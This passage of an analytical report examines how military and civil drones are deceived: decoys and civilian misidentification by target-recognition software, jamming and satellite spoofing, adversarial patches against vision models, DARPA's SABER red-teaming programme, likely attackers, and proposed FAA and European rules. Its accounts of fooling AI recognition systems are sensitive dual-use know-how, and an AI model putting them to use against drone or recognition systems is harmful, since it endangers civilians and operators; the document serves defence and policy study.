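Even imperfect decoys can change the economics. If 75% of guided drones hit what they aim at, an attacker needs about 1.3 drones for each hit. If every real gun has three decoys beside it and neither the software nor the operator can tell them apart, only a quarter of the drones go to real guns, and each real hit takes

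1 / (0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 5.3 drones.

That is close to the 5 to 10 unguided drones needed without decoys, at CSIS's hit rate of 10–20%. A heat camera can undo part of the decoys' advantage. According to CSIS, Skydio's can show whether a vehicle has run recently. A plain dummy would not imitate that heat.

The most serious error is a strike on the wrong object, because the victims may be civilians. Suppose the software flags 90% of military lorries and 2% of civilian vehicles as military. On a road with 50 civilian vehicles for every military lorry, it flags on average 1.0 civilian vehicles for every 0.9 military lorries, so more than half of the vehicles it flags are civilian. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would reduce the civilian share to 10%. A detector that does well in a test with mostly military vehicles can therefore be dangerous behind the front, where longer-range drones now search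 for supply lorries.

CSIS reports that ZIR, a Ukrainian maker of guidance software, lists infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, tanks and artillery among the things its product can identify. A separate class for civilian cars could help the software avoid them, but it could equally help it attack them, since armies also use ordinary cars and vans, and a van's appearance doesn't show who is inside.

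A person who confirms the target has the best chance of catching this third error, by noticing a child, a red cross or a queue at a shop. This depends on how clear the picture is and how much time the person has. CSIS puts the average recognition range in combat at about 1 km, up from 300 m, and a van at that distance may be only a few pixels across in a noisy video. An operator who has approved twenty correct proposals may also look less closely at the next. The CSIS and RSIS figures count hits but do not show how many were on misidentified targets, and wreckage alone rarely reveals whether a pilot or a program picked the wrong vehicle.

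### When the radio link fails

CSIS reported in 2025 that people still decided whether to attack and could override the automatic functions. But an override needs a working link, and terminal guidance is meant to finish the attack without one. If jamming cuts the link after the operator has confirmed a target, the operator can't call off the attack, even if the scene changes.

At 100 km/h a drone covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds. In that time a bus can pull up beside the target, or the tracker can switch to another vehicle, as it did in the simulated Banshee attacks. Only the software could then call off the strike, but a pixel lock does not identify the object it is following.

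Deciding whether a drone should continue its attack after losing contact with its operator involves a trade-off between resisting jamming and letting a person correct mistakes. If the drone always breaks off, any jammer can stop it and the guidance loses most of its military value, but if it always continues, nobody can correct a late mistake. A designer could allow it to continue only for a short time, inside a fixed area and towards the object that a person chose, and make it steer away if the object's appearance or movement changes abruptly. This would detect some cases where the drone switches to the wrong object, but not a passer-by who walks up to the right one.

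The risk grows if the software also finds the target. ZIR is working towards drones that search a zone and attack without any communication, which would make them autonomous weapons under the US definition. There might then be no person confirming the target, and every recognition error would lead to a mistaken attack unless the software itself aborts it.

### Testing recognition before an enemy does

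Retraining deals with disguises that somebody has already noticed. To find the others in advance, armed forces need a red team, a group of testers who try to deceive their own side's systems. Woo and Lee suggest hardening measures, such as training detectors on pictures with patches and checking whether detections stay consistent over successive images, but they did not test these measures.

Ukrainian makers encrypt the software on their drones, which makes it harder for Russia to examine a captured drone and prepare a white-box attack. CSIS also reports that many makers start from publicly available vision models, which an opponent can download too. If attacks developed on those models also work on the retrained versions, encryption protects less than it seems to. In EVD4UAV, attacks transferred unevenly between detectors, which suggests that makers have to test this for each model.

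The main public effort in the United States is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme of the military research agency DARPA. DARPA writes in *SABER* that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. The programme is to build a model red team to assess ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years.

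The tests are meant to be broader than the patch studies. Nathaniel Bastian, who runs the programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the drone under test has an ordinary camera and a thermal one, and the red team must consider effects on more than one sensor. The team will also receive different amounts of information about the system, which should show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge.

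In 2026 the programme was still at an early stage. DARPA announced a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems in February (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists an award of about $4.7 million dated 1 February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

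The plan Bastian described allows four months for preparation and nine for exercises with ground vehicles before the drone exercises begin. If the schedule started with the February contracts, the drone exercises would begin around March 2027. By then, Ukraine will have used automatic terminal guidance on a large scale for more than a year.

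## Whether terrorists and political groups would attack drones this way

Armed forces can take captured drones apart, put transmitters along a border and try again when an attempt fails. Terrorist cells and smuggling gangs have far fewer resources, so Russia's interference in the Baltic is a poor guide to what they would do.

Public discussion also tends to merge two threats: a group flying its own drone at a target, and a group feeding false data to somebody else's drone. In Colombia alone, armed groups attacked with their own drones several times a week in 2025. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a non-state group making another operator's drone fly to the wrong place or follow the wrong target.

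### Groups that fly their own drones

In Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State dropped small bombs on Iraqi troops from consumer quadcopters. In August 2018, drones carrying explosives blew up near a parade in Caracas where Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking. In November 2021, an explosive drone struck the Baghdad residence of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, who survived. The attackers controlled their own drones from the start, so they did not need to deceive any sensors.

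Drone attacks in Colombia rose sharply between 2024 and 2025. The Guardian reports that ACLED, an organisation that monitors conflicts, counted 38 attacks in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted 61 and 333. UNMAS (2026), the UN's mine action service, cites a rise of 445%, which matches the ministry's figures. But Ynetnews' *Colombian cartels send recruits to Ukraine to master killer drones* gives a ministry total of 264 for both years, well below the 394 in the Guardian's report. The exact number is uncertain, but even ACLED's lower count nearly quadrupled. Most of the attacks hit police, army patrols and rival armed groups.

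### Claims of deceived drones

The best-known claim about a non-state group concerns drones on the US border with Mexico. In December 2015 Timothy Bennett, a programme manager at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), said that traffickers were putting money into spoofing and jamming GPS. According to Defense One's *DHS* (2015), the department could not say how often this happened. Bennett complained that bad coordinates made it harder to map smuggling routes, but he did not describe a captured or crashed drone.

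A month later DHS said the statement was an error and nobody had spoofed the drones, according to RNT Foundation's *U.S. Official Says Cartels Jamming GPS on Southern Border* (2025). The foundation campaigns for navigation that is harder to disrupt, so it has no obvious reason to downplay the threat. The original claim still circulates. *Mexican Cartel Strategic Note No. 18*, for example, presents it as fact.

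In September 2025 Christopher Erickson, who handles navigation and radio spectrum for the US Air Force's space acquisition office, told a conference that GPS jamming along the border was increasing. He called it "very purposeful" and linked it to cartels moving things across the border. He is not reported to have named drones as the target, and the jamming could equally be aimed at tracking devices on vehicles.

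Al-Qaeda's interest in drones was more direct, because American drones were killing its members. Defense One's *Al-Qaeda reportedly targeting U.S. drones* (2013) summarises a Washington Post report on leaked intelligence documents, which traced the group's efforts back to 2006. In January 2011, US intelligence detected what it called the first observed test of a new terrorist GPS-jamming capability, in Pakistan's North Waziristan region. It was unclear whether al-Qaeda could use it effectively. The documents describe an attempt to cut drones off from their signals and guidance, which is easier than giving them a convincing false position.

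Several groups in the Middle East say they have taken over Israeli drones. Hezbollah announced in February 2024 that it had "taken control" of a Skylark reconnaissance drone in good condition, but did not say where or how, according to L'Orient Today's *What do we know about the Israeli Skylark drone intercepted by Hezbollah?*. Khalil Helou, a retired Lebanese general, told L'Orient Today that if the capture was real, Hezbollah had the means to hijack a radio-controlled drone. In that kind of hijacking, the attacker sends the drone commands in place of its pilot, and the drone's sensors still give correct readings.

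The other claims are weaker still. Palestinian Islamic Jihad said in April 2025 that it had seized two quadcopters over Gaza, but Dawn's *Quds Brigades claims to take control of Israeli quadcopters in Gaza* (2025) reports no method. When Hamas displayed a drone it said it had captured, The Jerusalem Post's *Hamas military wing releases pictures of 'captured' IDF drone* attributed the crash to a technical error. The Times of Israel's *Hamas says it captured Israeli drone* describes another case, in which Hamas said it had repaired a Skylark that fell in Gaza and put it into service. Recovering a fallen drone requires no influence over its flight.

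In January 2016 a hacking group called AnonSec published about 250 gigabytes of data that it said came from NASA's systems, and claimed that it had tried to crash a Global Hawk, a large unmanned aircraft, into the Pacific. Nextgov's *Hacking group claims to have cracked NASA drone* (2016) reported that NASA denied anyone had compromised control of the aircraft. By AnonSec's account, NASA removed the group from its systems before the plan succeeded.

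Iraqi insurgents reportedly intercepted video from American Predator and Shadow drones in 2009. The footage could have warned them that they were being watched, but the drones still flew as their pilots intended. Reports that call this "hacking drones" make attacks that deceive drones seem more common than they have been.

### How much the silence proves

A group that brought down a drone by deception might keep quiet about it, and the owner might record a technical fault. Suppose that the public learns of one such attack in five, and that each comes to light independently of the others. The chance that n attacks all stay hidden is then

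0.8ⁿ.

If each attack independently had a 20% chance of being confirmed, the chance of having no confirmed case would be 51% after three attacks and 11% after ten. On this assumption, the lack of a confirmed case is quite consistent with a handful of attacks but would be unlikely after a sustained campaign.

The one-in-five figure is invented, and the right figure surely differs between groups. Hezbollah and Hamas advertise captured drones, so their successes would probably become known, while smugglers gain nothing from publicity. Drones on a border also disappear for ordinary reasons, which makes a hidden attack hard to distinguish from an accident. In February 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone that it had mistaken for a threat (Fortune, 2026). If nobody had admitted the mistake, a cartel would have been an obvious suspect.

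### Open methods and cheap equipment

People who consider the threat serious usually begin with how much information is already public. *Trojan spoofing*, an article on threats to critical infrastructure, warns that guides, video demonstrations and spoofing applications are "available and accessible to anyone". The equipment is also cheap. According to the RNT Foundation, a presenter at a hackers' convention in August 2015 was selling GPS spoofer kits for about $300.

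Both points are true, but the 2015 price is also evidence against the conclusion people draw from it. If money and instructions had been the main obstacles, more than ten years at that price should have produced at least one clear case. The guides don't provide the live tracking and knowledge of the autopilot that Shepard and his colleagues needed at White Sands.

AI might close part of that gap. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* says that terrorists and violent extremists used AI applications for preliminary research when preparing attacks. An AI assistant that explains a technical paper saves a beginner time, but he still has to test the result on real aircraft, and such tests are conspicuous and in many countries illegal.

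The number of automated drones over towns is growing, and so is the number of people a diverted drone could hit. But most of these drones are small, and even one as heavy as Amazon's delivery drone would probably injure only the few people directly beneath it. The man who drove his car into a crowd in Munich in February 2025 killed two people and injured 57, according to Europol. Someone who wants many casualties has little reason to choose a harder method that would probably hurt fewer people. Infrastructure is more worrying, because disruption there doesn't depend on the drone's weight.

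Deniability appeals only to some attackers. Terrorism is meant to generate fear, as Europol notes, and a crash that everyone blames on a software fault does not do that. A group could claim the crash afterwards, but it would then lose its deniability. Attackers can also hide their identity when they use their own drone, and nobody claimed the strike on al-Kadhimi's residence. Deniability is most useful to a state that wants to damage an opponent without starting a war. Europol reports that such "hybrid threat actors" continued to use proxies for terrorist offences in 2025, and that the proxies may not know whose purpose they serve. A person who interferes with a drone for political ends may therefore be working for a government without knowing it.

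A group can also claim responsibility for an accident with little effort. If the Israeli explanation of the Gaza crash is right, Hamas gained some publicity from a drone that failed on its own. As more drones fly, more will fail, and anyone can claim credit for an unexplained crash. Operators can refute such claims more easily if they can quickly publish a flight log.

### Why a group might not bother

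Buying a drone is much easier than deceiving one. Anthony Crane, who works on counter-drone measures at US Customs and Border Protection, said in the Washington Examiner's *US officials gravely concerned cartels will take fight at border* that a smuggling tunnel takes a long time to build, but anyone can buy a drone at Walmart and fly it. *Moving Targets*, a July 2025 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, stresses that consumer drones are cheap and pose little risk to their operators.

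The comparison also explains why groups adopted drones but not methods of deceiving them. Islamic State could buy a stable quadcopter that a company had already developed for photographers, so it did not have to design one. Jammers are also available as finished products. Deceiving a chosen drone still requires research that must be repeated for each new situation, and few violent groups sustain research for long. Europol found that jihadists in the EU continued to discuss complex methods, but that a lack of operational experience or suitable contacts limited their ambitions.

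This argument applies only to someone who wants to strike a target, for whom any drone will do. Flying a second drone to the same place does not help a smuggler who wants the police drone overhead to stop watching, unless he means to ram the police drone. His alternatives are jamming, shooting, hiding or waiting.

There is evidence that attacks on image recognition often fail on products other than the one they were built against, which is a second reason for doubt. However, one of the umbrella patterns worked on three consumer drones from two makers. This reason doesn't apply to satellite navigation, because civil receivers of every brand use the same public signals. False signals can therefore affect many products at once, as they do around the Baltic, although the outcome is hard to predict because products react differently.

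Several attacks, including the umbrella and the device attached to a drone's gimbal, also require the attacker to get close to the drone, but the false satellite signals at White Sands came from a hilltop well away from the helicopter. The need to get close therefore stops most people who would attack a drone's camera, but it does little to prevent attacks on its satellite receiver.

The unpredictable result deters attackers who need a particular outcome. It may also deter political groups that avoid killing people. Europol recorded 12 left-wing and anarchist attacks in 2025, mainly against buildings and vehicles, with no reported victims. Such groups might want to disable a company's drone, but they can't be sure it will come down away from people. Unpredictability hardly matters to someone who only wants a drone gone, because a crash, an emergency landing and a flight home are all acceptable.

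### Security drones and drones with loads

These differences make disabling security drones the more likely crime. The motive is strong and recurs with every shipment or border crossing. The attacker knows roughly when the drone will be near, since it was sent to look for him, and he doesn't need to control where it goes to succeed.

He also seldom needs deception, because jamming takes less skill and may be enough to make the drone's position less accurate or break its radio link. But the operator notices when a drone is jammed and can send officers or another drone. An unnoticed false position could do more lasting damage to an investigation, because police might search the wrong valley or bring unreliable coordinates to court. Bennett's withdrawn claim described roughly this problem, and guarding against it is still sensible even though his example was wrong.

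Small police forces are the least able to pay for protection. Michael Buscher, whose company sold drones to forces near the border, told Defense One in 2015 that departments came to him with grants of $25,000, while the cameras alone on his drones started at $120,000. He had an interest in presenting cheaper drones as unsafe. Bennett gave a less self-interested reason for the lack of protection, the weight of the equipment. He put it at about five pounds for a 25-pound drone, though the electronics have improved since then.

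A group can also disable security equipment by force. At the start of its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Hamas used drones to attack observation posts on the Gaza border. A security budget spent entirely on defending against subtler attacks would leave equipment exposed to attacks like this.

Diverting a drone that carries a load is harder and usually less rewarding. The attacker has to know what is on board and bring the drone down somewhere useful to him, which takes the precise control that the Texas team found difficult. An ordinary parcel is rarely worth the effort, and an attacker can delay a medical delivery without steering the drone. Only military drones routinely carry explosives, and these fly mostly in war zones, where a non-state group can get munitions more easily by other means.

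### States, groups, insiders and individuals

The table compares the likely attackers. Its last column is a judgement based on the evidence above, because nobody has a count of attempts.

| Attacker | Motive | Skill | Access | Likelihood of deceiving a drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Defence of its territory, or pressure that it can deny | High, with specialist units and test ranges | Can reach drones from far away and examine captured ones | Already happening with satellite signals |
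| Criminal group | Escaping surveillance, repeatedly | Can pay for equipment and experts | Often close to the drones that watch it | Plausible, but jamming is more likely |
| Terrorist or insurgent group | Fear and publicity, or protection from enemy drones | Varies from very low to near-military | Good in a war zone, poor elsewhere | Low, and higher for groups under drone attack |
| Insider | Money, grievance or ideology | Knows the actual system | Best of all | Rare, but the most capable individual |
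| Lone individual | Fear, attention, privacy or mischief | Usually low, with exceptions | Whatever is in view | Low for serious harm, higher for nuisance |

States, unlike terrorists and political groups, have already attacked drones this way. Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, blamed Russian jamming and spoofing for stray drones as early as August 2025, according to SOFX's *Ukrainian drone crashes in Estonia, Russian GPS jamming blamed*.

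Insiders deserve more attention than they get in discussions of terrorism. The simulated landing attack required access that a stranger would struggle to get but a maintenance technician could well have. However, the technician could usually do harm more simply, by changing a route or damaging a part, and he would be one of the few suspects.

Most lone attackers show no sign of technical ambition. Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 terrorist attacks completed in the EU in 2025, and nine of those 12 involved a blade. The exceptions may come from outside the established ideologies. Europol describes the Com network, a loose online scene whose members often want status above all. One branch specialises in ransomware and other digital disruption. Its members have some of the relevant skills and might enjoy the attention, but this is speculation, as Europol reports no interest in drones among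 them.

The estimate for insurgents is the most likely to change. Ynetnews reports that Colombian cartels send recruits to Ukraine to learn to use attack drones. Recruits who learn to fly there also learn what jamming does to a drone, and some may come home able to use jamming against the Colombian army's aircraft.

### What official assessments mention

Recent official warnings concentrate on drones that a group flies itself. Europol says that terrorists and violent extremists remained interested in innovative methods, including 3D-printed weapons and drones, and regularly featured drones in their propaganda in 2025. Its discussion of attack modes does not mention deceiving other people's drones. EU countries reported 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks. The methods were stabbing, bombing, arson, shooting, damage to property and vehicle ramming, and were unspecified in four cases. These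 categories describe how an attacker caused harm, so a bomb delivered by drone would presumably count as a bombing.

The United Nations has a similar emphasis. UNOCT (2024), a global report from the UN's Office of Counter-Terrorism, covers the threat from non-state groups' drones and discusses at length how the groups acquire them. The UN mine action service's June 2026 account of Colombia is about explosives.

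American officials also speak mostly about attacks carried out with drones. A DHS official named Willoughby told senators it was "only a matter of time" before drones targeted Americans or law enforcement in the border region, according to Mexico News Daily's *US official claims cartels are conducting thousands of drone ops*. *On the Horizon*, a March 2025 article from the Combating Terrorism Center, argues that counter-drone systems and the laws that govern them are struggling to keep up. The exception is the remark about deliberate jamming by Erickson, a navigation specialist speaking at a navigation conference.

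The emphasis on groups' own drones is reasonable, since those drones are killing people now. It may also reflect how incidents are recorded. Counter-terrorism agencies record attacks and arrests, while navigation specialists record interference, and a police drone that drifts off course during a smuggling operation may not clearly fall under either. Agencies could fix this with little effort by agreeing on a common way to report suspected jamming, spoofing and tracking errors, with the flight log attached and ordinary faults marked as such. After a few years, these reports would be a better basis for estimating how often non-state groups deceive drones than the absence of a confirmed case.

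## What aviation and weapons rules require

The United States has proposed Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight. It would require operators to report suspected attacks on drones, and makers to meet certain conditions before their drones could fly this way. As proposed, the rule could probably allow a drone that copes well when its sensors break but badly when an attacker deceives them.

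### The American rule in December 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, on 7 August 2025. It covers low-altitude work such as parcel delivery, farming and aerial surveying, as well as the services that manage drone traffic.

Congress gave the agency until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. The White House office that reviews regulations received the text on 10 July and still had it in early December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. An executive order had set an earlier target of 1 February. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* attributes the delay to a government shutdown and a second round of public comments in January.

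Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, told an industry event that "what's been out in the public is very much what's coming". The proposal is therefore a good guide to the final rule, though no drone has to comply with it yet. Meachum also said the department had taken its time because it did not want to lock itself into particular technologies. That caution is sensible in a field that changes quickly, but the effect of a rule that sets goals instead of naming equipment depends heavily on how makers prove they have met those goals.

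### Which attacks a maker would have to resist

The FAA starts by treating drones as networked computers. MeriTalk's *FAA Proposes Tougher Cyber Rules for Drones in New Flight Plan* quotes the agency as saying that drones would face "many of the same cybersecurity risks as other connected technologies". This is true, but an attacker can deceive a drone's sensors without getting into a network.

Makers would have to protect a drone's equipment, systems and networks from "Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions". According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025), this term covers cyber attacks such as malware and tampering with the software supply chain, but not physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming. The firm does not mention spoofing. The duty might cover it, because a counterfeit satellite signal is intentional, unauthorised and electronic. But a maker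 could argue that spoofing is radio interference, like jamming, and gives the attacker no access to the drone's systems.

The table applies these terms and the proposed reporting duty for operators to the kinds of attacks already described. It is an interpretation, not an FAA ruling.

| Attack | Would the maker have to protect against it? | Would the operator have to report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software that alters sensor data | Yes | Yes, as unauthorised access |
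| Jamming | No | If the operator loses control of the drone |
| Spoofing | Unclear | If a false position counts as loss of control |
| Printed umbrella or copied landing marker | Probably not | If a wrong movement counts as loss of control |
| Sound device attached to the gimbal | Probably not | Yes, as unauthorised access to the aircraft |

The duty best fits the simulated landing attack, because that attacker needed access to the data inside the drone. It is least suited to the attacks researchers have carried out on drones in flight, such as the false satellite signals at White Sands and the umbrella.

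The proposal doesn't prescribe a cybersecurity standard for makers either. The FAA expects to accept a standard with requirements similar to those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk. Following such a guide would make drones harder to break into, but a company could follow it carefully and still sell a drone that accepts any well-formed satellite signal. Whether makers adopt protections such as signal authentication would then depend on the detailed standards or on their customers.

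ASSURE (2021), a university alliance that studies drones for the FAA, had already pointed to this gap. It concluded that industry standards bodies needed to provide better safeguards against the loss, jamming and spoofing of both GPS and ADS-B, the system by which aircraft broadcast their positions. Much of its test data came from simulated flights, so the report is better evidence that safeguards are needed than of how well any particular one works.

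### Why failure rates don't carry over to an attacker

Engineers often show that an aircraft is safe by multiplying failure rates. If a satellite receiver gives a badly wrong position once in 1,000 flights, and so does a camera system, the two fail together on

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of flights, or once in a million. This holds only if one failure makes the other no more likely. An attacker who sets out to deceive both sensors breaks that condition, and a shared defect can break it too, as the MK30 crashes suggest.

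Let q be the share of flights that someone attacks, s the share of those attacks that deceive both sensors, and p₁ and p₂ the two random failure rates. The chance of a double failure is then roughly

q × s + (1 − q) × p₁ × p₂.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone attacks one flight in 10,000 and half of the attacks succeed. The first term is then 50 in a million, and the second is 1 in a million. If the maker makes both sensors ten times more reliable, the total falls only from about 51 to 50 in a million. If it halves the attacker's success rate instead, the total falls to about 26 in a million.

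The value of q is also much harder to estimate than a failure rate, because parts tend to wear out at a fairly predictable pace, while attacks depend on people's decisions. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the trade body for air traffic control providers, cites a rise in jamming and spoofing incidents worldwide from an average of 300 a day in January 2024 to more than 3,000 a day in August. A safety case based on January's rate would have been wrong by a factor of ten by August. An average over all flights can also understate the danger to the few flights that someone has a reason to attack.

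A regulator can avoid guessing q by setting a limit on s, which testers can measure. They could expose a drone to a sudden false jump in position, a slow drift, and a signal that was false from the start. In each test, they would record how far off course the drone flew before it raised an alarm and what it did next. They could run the satellite-signal tests in a closed chamber, as researchers did with DJI and Autel drones. Switching the signal off would not be enough, because that tests only how the drone responds to losing its position fix.

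The testers would also have to know how the defence works and adapt their attacks to it, as the FlyTrap team did. A certificate based only on attacks that were not adapted to the defence could be badly misleading.

### Reports within 96 hours

Under the proposal, operators would have to report any security incident that led to loss of control of the drone, or to unauthorised access to their aircraft, premises, cargo, networks or data. The report would have to describe the vulnerability and what the operator had done about it. The duty would apply both to operators who need only an FAA permit, for lower-risk work such as parcel delivery, and to those who need a full certificate.

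The deadline is 96 hours after the incident happens, not after someone discovers it, so operators can miss it when an attack is meant to go unnoticed. If an operator reviews its flight logs once a week, any incident from the first three days of that week is already overdue by the time of the review. That would be 43% of attacks if they are spread evenly over the week. A deadline that ran from discovery would be fairer, provided that operators were also required to check for attacks.

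A spoofed drone may not fit the term "loss of control", because it flies steadily and obeys its software. An attack that the drone detects and survives would not have to be reported unless the attacker also gained unauthorised access. The FAA would therefore hear about some successful attacks but few failed ones, even though failed attempts would give the earliest sign that somebody was trying.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, objects that the reporting duty is already too broad. In comments to the government, it argued that reporting all unauthorised access to goods or loading areas is unrealistic given how drone delivery works, and asked for a definition limited to effects on operational safety. The objection is reasonable for parcels, because a large number of petty theft reports would make the useful ones harder to find. But the narrower definition might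 also exclude copying a drone's software to prepare an attack. The FAA could drop the requirement to report unauthorised access to parcels and add suspected jamming, spoofing and tracking errors.

Makers would have ten days to report any "identified hazard" in a model the FAA had accepted. The proposal does not define "hazard", but Crowell & Moring think the FAA could reasonably include cybersecurity incidents. On a similarly broad reading, a maker that received a report like the FlyTrap team's would have to pass it on to the FAA. At present, the public depends on the company or the researchers to disclose the flaw.

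### Europe and the meaning of "integrity"

European regulators assess many riskier drone flights with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which assigns each operation a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level. Operators need stronger evidence of safety at higher levels.

In satellite navigation, "integrity" means how far a user can trust the computed position. One measure of it is the protection level, a distance that the true error should exceed only with a stated, very small probability. If errors along one line follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 m, and the permitted probability is one in ten million, the protection level is

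5.3 × 3 m ≈ 16 m.

A drone that computes a protection level of 16 m can stay at least that far from an obstacle, or abandon the flight if the level grows too large. Few drones on the market compute a protection level, and the existing standards are for crewed aircraft. A standard designed for drones would make flights over towns safer.

A protection level would not necessarily guard against spoofing, because its calculation relies on a model of ordinary errors and faults. Counterfeit signals that agree with one another can look cleaner than genuine ones, so a receiver might report a protection level of 16 m around a position that is 60 km wrong. An approval under SORA that relied on this figure alone would have the same weakness as the American proposal. The drone would also need to check its position against a source that the forged signals cannot change, such as a camera or an inertial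 sensor.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has started a project on resilient navigation and is surveying drone operators. It says it needs to understand jamming and spoofing better as flights beyond visual line of sight become routine, but that the survey does not change its position on drones using satellite navigation. The CAA acknowledges that the evidence is incomplete, and the survey may produce the incident data that both it and American regulators lack.

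### How a false position misleads traffic management

A drone flying beyond visual line of sight shares low airspace with other drones, helicopters and light aircraft. The FAA proposes to certify companies that would supply operators with flight planning, live tracking and warnings of conflicts. Much of this service depends on positions that the aircraft themselves report.

Suppose two drones are at x₁ and x₂ along a line, and their satellite positions have errors e₁ and e₂. The traffic service calculates the gap between them as

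(x₂ − x₁) + (e₂ − e₁).

If two drones are 20 m apart and the service has the first one's position right but the second one's wrong by +80 m, the gap appears to be a safe 100 m. If both positions are wrong by the same 80 m, the gap appears correct, but either drone could hit a crane or an aircraft whose reported position is accurate.

If false signals gave every drone the same position, as they have often done to ships in the Baltic, the service would warn of collisions between drones that were far apart. Its instructions to separate could then send them into real danger.

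Checking whether a drone keeps to its filed route would not expose the error, because a captured drone reports positions on that route while it flies somewhere else.

False signals can also affect many drones at once. If 50 drones are in the air and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of losing its position, the chance that five or more lose theirs is about two in a billion. A traffic service that assumed independent failures would have little reason to keep landing places free for all 50, yet one transmitter might affect them all. Crewed aviation has a related problem. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, treats satellite interference as a hazard to surveillance and communications as well as to navigation.

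The proposed right-of-way rules would make reported positions matter more. Drones would have to yield to every crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position by ADS-B, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In some areas, crewed aircraft that broadcast no position would have to yield to drones. More than half of the original comments concerned right of way, and AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that the January round dealt with this and with the broadcasting devices. Even if an aircraft's device is working, a false position might make a drone swerve towards the aircraft.

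Autonomy Global's opinion piece *Why GPS-Only Solutions Are Not Enough* criticises the proposal for not requiring an independent check on broadcast positions. The criticism is fair. Radar can provide such a check, though it has difficulty detecting small drones flying low. Ground receivers could also locate a drone by timing its radio broadcasts, much as researchers located the jammers near Kaliningrad. Either would cost money, so a regulator might reasonably start with the busiest areas.

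The RNT Foundation writes in *When GNSS degradation affects more than navigation* (2026) that FAA drone rules, as it understands them, make "little to no mention" of positioning, navigation and timing. This seems too sweeping for the proposed Part 108, since the FAA lists the term among the abbreviations it uses frequently in the proposal. That listing alone does not mean the rule would require a drone to detect a false position.

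### Where a drone comes from and how well it senses

Restrictions on foreign-made drones are meant to stop a foreign supplier, or a government with power over it, from collecting data, inserting harmful code or cutting off spare parts. A requirement for robust sensing would instead apply to how a drone behaves when its input is false, whoever built it.

Replacing a foreign drone with a domestic one does not by itself make deception harder, because both rely on the same civil satellite signals. The MK30, an American company's drone, accepted a false height.

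The two kinds of rule overlap where an attacker needs access to the inside of the drone. A trusted supplier makes it less likely that a component arrives already altered, which would help against an attack like the simulated landing. A police force that buys an approved domestic drone reduces the risk from that route of attack, but it still needs to find out what the drone does when its camera data conflicts with its satellite position.

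### Closing airspace without stopping drones

On 6 May 2026 the FAA proposed a way for owners of fixed sites to apply for restrictions on drone flights over their sites. Congress had asked for this in 2016, and the comment period ran until 6 July, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). State law may also restrict flights over critical infrastructure.

A restriction would not give the site owner authority to stop a drone that violated it. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Releases Section 2209 NPRM* reports that the FAA's proposed rule does not authorise jamming, capture or other countermeasures, or extend anyone's existing powers to use them. An owner who wanted to spoof an intruding drone would need authority from another law.

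One good reason to keep these powers narrow is that a jammer or spoofer can affect every receiver within range, including those on ambulance helicopters and other people's drones. Another is that even a trained, authorized force can pick the wrong target, as the US military did when it shot down a border agency's drone with a laser.

Operators also need accurate position data to follow the restrictions. A spoofed delivery drone could enter closed airspace while its operator, relying on its software, believed it was outside. The site's guards would see an intruder, and the operator's records would show the wrong position. An independent position record would help establish whether the operator had broken the rule or someone else had caused the intrusion.

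### Weapons and an adversary who adapts

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, is based on the assumption that an enemy will interfere, and it requires testing against adversaries' countermeasures. Evidence that a weapon survives random faults would not be enough to meet this requirement. In this respect the directive is stricter than the civil proposal.

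Rules that require testing still leave someone to judge which countermeasures are realistic, how much the enemy knows about the software and how many errors are acceptable. Before 2023, for example, testers who tried only known camouflage would probably not have thought of putting tyres on a bomber's wings. There is little evidence to guide these judgements, which is one reason DARPA set up its SABER programme.

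The number of tests also matters. Suppose a guided drone faces the same decoy 30 times and never attacks the wrong object. If its true error rate were 10%, it would still have about a 4% chance of making no errors, so the trials rule out a rate much above 10% but don't rule out 5%. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 trials without an error, and the result would apply only to that decoy and those conditions.

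Retraining makes this harder, because a team that updates a recognition model within days to deal with a new disguise has no time for 300 flights, and the new version may fail on something the old one recognised. Simulation can cover many more cases, but results for printed patches show that effects measured on a computer do not always occur in flight. A commander may have to choose between a well-tested model that the enemy has learned to deceive and a newer one that has barely been tested. A sensible compromise would be to repeat a fixed set of tests after every update, with an emphasis on civilian vehicles, and to limit where the weapon may be used until flight trials of the new version are complete.
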